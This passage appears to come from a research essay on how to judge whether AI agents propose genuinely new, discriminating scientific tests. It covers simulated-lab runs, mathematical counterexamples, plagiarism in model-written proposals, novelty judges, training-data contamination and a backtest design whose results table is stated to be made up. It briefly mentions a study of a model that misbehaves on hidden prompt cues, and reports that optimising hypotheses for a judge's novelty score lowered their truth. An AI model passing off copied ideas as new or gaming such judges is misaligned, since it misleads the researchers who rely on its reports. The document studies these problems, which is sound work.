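The true flaws were minor, and none affected the evidence used for scoring. In one task, two instruments used inconsistent models of the same voltage. Elsewhere, a clock gave different times in three answers.

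The false alarms are more revealing because they show that an agent that expects a faulty simulator can mistake valid evidence for a flaw. On a task based on public data, every reading that the agent called physically implausible was a real measurement. On two tasks, it also reported as a flaw the evidence that Wan and Zhu had included to distinguish the right explanation from the wrong ones.

These runs are not strong evidence that agents miss serious flaws, because the simulator may have had none. Wan and Zhu had tested it heavily, and they decided which of its flaws counted as minor. A better experiment would be to plant a few serious flaws in the programs that calculate the readings and check whether the agent reports them.

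Agents showed some inventiveness in the ordinary runs, where they investigated the laboratory and not the simulator. Wan and Zhu compared 104 successful runs with the route an expert would take. More than a third of the agents' requests had no counterpart on that route, and most of these were controls the agents had designed themselves. In 16 of the runs, agents supported a central conclusion partly with a different kind of experiment from the expert's.

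In one example, three agents independently ran a small pilot that varied two preparation steps together to find out whether a sample had clotted or lacked a reagent. The two explanations predict different results, so the test is specific to the claim. No one had suggested it to the agents, but varying two steps at once is standard practice, so the procedure is not new.

But in the same benchmark, Opus 5.5's most common serious error was accepting an explanation without testing it against the alternatives, which accounted for 7 of its 16 failed runs. When a sugar measurement in oysters came out about 30% too low, the model checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out as the cause. It never tested the step that transferred one microlitre of sample, which was delivering only about 70% of the intended amount.

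### Why the successes are mostly in mathematics

A mathematical conjecture specifies what would refute it. Anyone trying to disprove the Jacobian conjecture knew to look for a map with a constant determinant that sends two different points to the same point. In the oyster case, nobody could have told the agent in advance that a faulty transfer would count against its explanation, so the agent had to think of that possibility itself.

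Refuting a conjecture also requires few side assumptions. The two points of the Jacobian counterexample cannot be blamed on a faulty instrument or sample, so the refutation requires much less judgement than an experimental test.

The third reason is that wrong attempts are easy to rule out. A false counterexample fails as soon as someone does the calculation, and a program such as Lean can check every step of a longer argument. Agents can therefore make thousands of bad guesses as long as one is good. In the simulated laboratories, by contrast, two out of three reported flaws were not real, and a person had to go through them all. Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure for its automated researchers, and suggests that evaluating experiments may become a greater bottleneck than thinking of them.

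Publicity also exaggerates the pattern, because an agent's search for a counterexample usually makes news only if it refutes the conjecture. The famous cases show that agents can refute important claims, but not how often their attempts succeed.

### From a counterexample to a test

A counterexample settles one claim, whereas researchers can run the weight-randomisation test on many saliency methods and learn something whether each method passes or fails.

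A failed search for a counterexample is much less informative than a successful one. Able mathematicians studied the Jacobian conjecture for 87 years without discovering that it was false in three dimensions. The 3SUM hypothesis survived decades of attempts to find a faster algorithm. In Mayo's terms, neither had passed a severe test, because the searches had little chance of finding the flaw.

The unit distance proof comes closest to a new kind of test. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the proof's core technique within a week and disproved another major conjecture. Mathematicians can now test a conjecture about arrangements of points by building arrangements from number systems of growing degree and checking whether the conjecture holds for them. Nobody seems to have tried quite this approach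 on such problems before the model did, although the number systems were familiar from coding theory.

Two things count against giving it the top grade. People, not the model, recognised that the technique would work on a second target. The technique may also be a weak test that refutes only a few false conjectures. Mathematicians could estimate its power by trying it on conjectures about distances that other methods have already disproved and counting how many it refutes.

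## How could one show that a test proposed by an agent is new?

A test is new only if nobody has proposed it before, and a search that finds nothing cannot prove this. Mathematicians have run into the same problem with the questions Paul Erdős left behind, even though a public website tracks which ones are still open. Sawhney and Sellke report in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that they found published solutions to ten problems the site had not marked as solved. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini on 700 problems listed as open and settled the status of 13. Eight already had solutions in the literature, and the solutions to the other five seemed new.

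Some earlier solutions are found only after an AI has solved the problem again. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cites a community wiki that records AI work on Erdős problems. The wiki lists about 60 results, obtained with little human help, for which nobody has found comparable literature, and about 25 more for which someone later did. So about three in ten results that once looked new were not, and the share may rise as people keep searching.

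Searching for predecessors is a way to test whether a proposal is new, and this test is more severe the more often the search finds a predecessor when there is one. Suppose half of an agent's proposed tests have a predecessor. If a search finds 60% of predecessors, a proposal for which it finds none still has a 29% chance of being old. If the search finds 95%, the chance is 5%. The search for earlier solutions to Erdős problem 728 is therefore some evidence that the solution was new. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the person who searched had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was supposed to have solved first, and this time found none. The write-up says that one may still exist.

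Tests are harder to look up than theorems. No website lists them, their procedures often appear only in an appendix, and another field may use the same test under a different name, as neuroscientists did when they scanned a dead salmon.

### Copies that look new

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 research proposals and papers written by language models. The experts found that 24% copied or borrowed heavily from earlier work without credit, and the researchers whose work was used confirmed this. The figure was 36% when it included cases where those researchers could not be reached. One proposal described a "resonance graph" that corresponded to the "weighted adjacency matrix" of a published paper. Experts in a previous study had reviewed this proposal without noticing the overlap.

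Telling the experts to presume copying may have made them too suspicious, and in four cases the original authors substantially lowered a similarity score. But the system that produced most of the proposals had its own check for copying, which discarded only about 1% of them.

Gupta and Pruthi also measured how well such checks work. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o could detect the copying. Given the original paper, both models identified about 89% of the copies. When they had to find the original with an academic search engine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 51% and GPT-4o detected 69%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 it was given. These models date from 2024, and current agents can probably search much better. Planting disguised copies would measure their detection rate, which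 is required for the calculation above.

The 24% consists of 14% of documents whose method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and 10% whose method combined parts of two or three. A test that combines parts of earlier papers could still be new, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks were.

### Judges of novelty

Automatic judges of novelty also have trouble recognizing an idea whose parts are scattered across earlier papers. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, tested ten systems by changing the collection of earlier papers each system compared a paper against. Adding an exact copy of the paper to the collection should have lowered its novelty score, but with the judge from The AI Scientist, the score fell only 70% of the time. When they reworded the paper's claims and spread them over several other papers, that judge did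 no better than chance.

OpenNovelty, which must cite evidence for its assessments, did much better. It traced every exact copy and about 77% of the scattered claims, with no false alarms in 99 unaltered cases. It would be a good first filter for proposed tests, but a person would still have to decide whether anyone had combined the parts before.

Human ratings are also an imperfect measure of novelty. ICLR reviewers gave papers a separate novelty rating in 2022 and 2023. Liu and Zhai took 200 papers that reviewers agreed were very high or very low in technical novelty, and found that the rating matched the decision to accept or reject in 93.5% of cases. This may be because new work tends to be good, but reviewers may also call a paper unoriginal because they dislike it.

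Human experts and language models can also disagree about which of two ideas is more original. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions written by GPT-5.5 with questions that published papers had pursued. Two experts judged 50 pairs without knowing which question was which. One considered the published question less obvious in 78% of the pairs, and the other in 56%. Two language models preferred GPT-5.5's question, in 82% and 52% of the pairs. The experts agreed with each other on only 60% of the pairs, so a single verdict is weak evidence, but overall the experts favored the published questions and the models favored GPT-5.5's.

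The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and too close to one earlier paper. Those are fair criticisms of research questions, but a test of a specific claim should be narrow. Experts who grade such tests would need instructions to ignore scope, or they would mark down good tests.

An idea's ratings can also change once somebody carries it out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent an average of 103 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, written either by a human expert or by an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before the work, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.78 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.91. Afterwards, the averages were 4.73 and 4.90, so the AI ideas lost their lead, though the small human advantage was not statistically significant. The AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell further,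 from 6.00 to 4.13. A test that sounds ingenious could also lose its high rating if running it shows that no realistic result would count against the claim, so the agent should run its tests before anyone grades them.

### Comparing proposals with later work

Another approach checks whether researchers later did what a model proposed, rather than asking judges whether the proposal is new. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) had Llama 3.3 propose 200 AI research ideas as if it were June 2023, then compared them with 27,589 papers from the next 30 months. When the model first read related papers, 81% of its ideas resembled at least one later paper, compared with 42% when it did not.

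Among the ideas based on reading, those that a language-model judge rated as more novel tended to score lower against later work (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang concludes that such judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. However, a truly original idea is less likely to occur to someone else within 30 months, so a good judge could have produced the same correlation. Jiang acknowledges that the method undervalues original ideas. The model's training data also ran to December 2023, six months past the test date, so it may have included some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate.

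An experiment posted online in July 2026 looked at follow-up experiments, which are closer to tests. The experimenters showed seven models only the main finding of each of four AI safety papers and asked them to propose the hidden follow-up experiments, up to 64 at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 judged which proposals matched a hidden experiment. Together the models found all eight in one paper but only two of seven in another, which was about a model that misbehaves when a prompt contains certain cues. Some of their other proposals for that paper were sensible, such as giving the model to a person who had not seen its training data to see whether they could find the cues. These proposals got no credit because they were not among the paper's experiments.

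The experimenters had shown each model the shortened paper and asked whether it recognised the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered yes for one of the papers, and the experimenters marked those results as contaminated. A commenter pointed out that Haiku's training data could not have included that paper, because Anthropic had released Haiku two months before the paper appeared.

The experimenters agreed that their check was poor and tried another, asking the models to name each paper's authors from its title. No model could name any of the disputed paper's authors. Three models named four of another paper's five authors, probably because the same people had written a well-known earlier paper on the subject. The commenter suggested asking a model for everything it can recall about a paper and comparing the answer with the guesses of a model trained before the paper appeared.

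A model's own report is therefore weak evidence of whether it has read something. The model may reproduce an argument without any sign of where it came from, a risk that Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

Dates are more reliable, but only if experimenters choose the right ones. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that models sometimes know about events after the stated end of their training data, so a model's release date is a safer limit. Restricting a web search to old pages is not safe, because search engines misdate pages and use newer knowledge to rank old ones. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) also reports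 that later material gets past date filters.

### A dated backtest

A better experiment would use claims that a new test overturned after the release of the agent's model. The model could not have read that test, and its later publication is some evidence that the field did not have it before. Experimenters would mix in claims of the same kind and age that had survived serious attempts to refute them. Otherwise the agent could guess that every claim was false. The experiment would run as follows:

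1. The agent receives each claim with its data and code, and a fixed copy of the literature from before anyone overturned any of the claims. It has no access to the web.
2. It writes down five tests per claim. For each, it states the failure hypothesis, the procedure and the result that would count against the claim.
3. It runs the tests, and rejects the claim if at least one of them gives such a result.
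4. A second agent, built on the same model and with the same budget, also runs five tests per claim, but has to choose them from a checklist of established checks compiled from the old literature.
5. Human experts who do not know how the claims fared also propose and run five tests for each.

Rejecting a false claim is a hit, and rejecting a sound one is a false alarm. The table shows made-up results for 20 false and 20 sound claims. The last row shows an agent that rejects everything.

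| | Hits | False alarms | Hits that the checklist agent missed | Share of hits that the checklist agent missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free agent | 12 | 4 | 5 | 42% |
| Checklist agent | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Human experts | 11 | 2 | 5 | 45% |
| Agent that rejects everything | 20 | 20 | 12 | 60% |

Four false alarms would not be surprising, because five independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would together reject four or five of the 20 sound claims on average.

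Some of the free agent's five extra hits may be luck, which weakens them as evidence that it can go beyond the checklist. Suppose three of its four false alarms were among the 18 sound claims that the checklist agent accepted, a rate of one in six. At that rate, it would have rejected two of the 12 false claims that the checklist agent missed, even if its tests could not tell false claims from sound ones. That would leave only about three of the five extra hits to explain.

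Even those three are weak evidence. If the free agent's rejections were unrelated to whether a claim was false, it would still do at least this well about 14% of the time. Forty claims are too few. With 60 false and 60 sound claims and the same proportions, that probability would be about 1%.

The experimenters would next have to grade the tests behind the extra hits. Specialists who do not know where a test came from could compare it part by part with the old literature. Suppose they find one established check that the checklist had left out, three claim-specific tests, and one test whose procedure they cannot find anywhere. That last test would be a candidate for a new kind of test. But about two of the five hits were probably luck, and the candidate's hit might be one of them. The experimenters could check this by running the candidate on more claims already known to be false or sound.

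### Why a test has to be both new and discriminating

The agent that rejects everything has the largest share of hits that the checklist agent missed, so that share can be interpreted only alongside the agent's false alarms. An agent could also fill its list with procedures that nobody had proposed because they test nothing. By contrast, the checklist agent tells false claims from sound ones fairly well but invents no new tests.

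Rewarding apparent novelty can make agents' hypotheses less likely to be true. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) had agents propose hypotheses about how settings affect the performance of neural networks. A program could check every hypothesis against complete tables of results. When Yang and Shi tuned a scaffold to raise a language-model judge's score for novelty and quality, the score rose, but the share of hypotheses that were true fell by 46–68%. They tuned only one scaffold this way, but the effect appeared with all three models that used it.

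They also devised a score that combines both properties. A panel of other models estimates the probability π that a hypothesis is true. A true hypothesis earns 1 − π, and a false one loses π. For example, a hypothesis that the panel gives a 30% probability earns 0.7 if true and loses 0.3 if false. A backtest could similarly give more credit for a hit if other models rarely propose the same test, while still subtracting for false alarms. This would measure only how unusual a test is among models, so specialists would still have to check the literature for earlier versions.

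### Allowing for memory

Few claims would qualify for a backtest of the newest models, because these models were released so recently. Experimenters could add claims overturned before the release and estimate how much the model's memory helped. However, Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that comparing a model's results on claims overturned before and after its release is not a valid way to make this estimate. They gave five leading models forecasting questions whose answers became known only after each model's training cutoff. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, because models know more about the period just before their cutoff and their knowledge then goes stale.

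One proposed remedy is to add a second model that cannot have read any of the answers. Suppose a newer model catches 75% of the false claims overturned before its release and 60% of those overturned later. An older model, released before any of the claims were overturned, catches 50% and 45% of the same two groups. The older model's 5-point drop cannot come from memory of the answers. If outdated knowledge affects both models equally, memory accounts for about 10 points of the newer model's 15-point drop.

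Even a vague memory can distort the results. If the agent also estimates how likely each claim is to be false, a memory that moves the estimate halfway to the right answer removes 75% of its squared error.

### Tests that no human has thought of

The backtest relies on what people have found so far, and a claim that has survived may still be false. Before July 2026, the experimenters would have put the Jacobian conjecture among the surviving claims. If an agent refuted a surviving claim with a valid test that no human had thought of, the experimenters would record a false alarm, so specialists would have to examine every false alarm. If one of the four in the table were a real refutation, the free agent would have 13 hits on 21 false claims and three false alarms on 19 sound ones.

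The overturned claims are also an unrepresentative sample of false claims, since people found a flaw in each. An agent that misses the same flaws as people would still do well on them. The agent must also be able to run its tests, which favours fields such as machine learning and economics, where many claims rest on shareable data and code. The best human experts in a field are the most likely to have heard which claims were overturned, so the human group might have to come from neighbouring specialities.

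A live experiment would avoid the problem of memory. Paleka and colleagues consider it ideal to ask forecasters about events that have not happened yet, then wait. Agents could similarly register dated tests of claims that researchers believe today, and laboratories could run them. This could take years, but it could credit a test that no human had thought of, because the evidence would come from the test's results on the original claim and on others, and would not require people to have overturned the claim first.
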